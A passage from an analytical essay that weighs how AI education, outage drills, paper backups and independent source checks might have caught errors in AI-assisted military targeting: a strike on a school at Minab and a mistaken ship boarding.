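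AI education could have corrected the same misunderstanding about Maven, but only if the course covered that system. The analyst may already have known that chatbots invent things, as almost everyone who uses them does, but knowing this doesn't ensure that someone will open the manifest to check a particular answer. In the West Point study, people who knew more about AI didn't make fewer errors once the researchers controlled for whether participants were cadets.

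Turning Maven off for an exercise would have shown how well the staff could build a target list by hand, but if they had used the same database, they would have chosen the same building. An exercise that corrupted the data could have helped if the false items included old records. An outage exercise would have helped even less in the ship's case, because the people planning the boarding were reading a report and may not have been using the chatbot at all.

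Using paper would have preserved both errors, because a printout repeats whatever is in the database or report behind it. Working by hand would have slowed the campaign, though. At four files an hour, the rate of the hypothetical staff described earlier, 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, or more than ten days without a break, so commanders would have had to strike fewer places on the first day. The school might still have been hit, because the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list.

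An independent source check had the best chance of catching the error at Minab, provided that it didn't rely on the same database entry as the other reviews. Even a current satellite image might not have been enough, since Albergotti notes that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared the image with older ones. They needed to find out what the building was being used for at the time. That information was on the school's website and apparently also in the 2019 note, which the targeting staff would have found only by searching beyond their own database.

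Such a check has drawbacks. If it had wrongly held up 5 percent of 1,000 sound targets, commanders would have had to postpone 50 strikes or settle the doubts quickly. Searching the public internet for places in Iran just before a surprise attack might also have revealed the plan, so the staff would have needed a secure way to search.

For the ship, officials did go back to the underlying intelligence, and they found the error. It is unclear from accounts of CNN's report what prompted the check, which may have been a standing procedure or one sceptical officer. A headquarters could make such checks routine by requiring someone other than a report's author to examine the original evidence before anyone starts an armed operation based on the report. There is usually time for this at sea, because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour and aircraft can follow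 it while someone reads the manifest.
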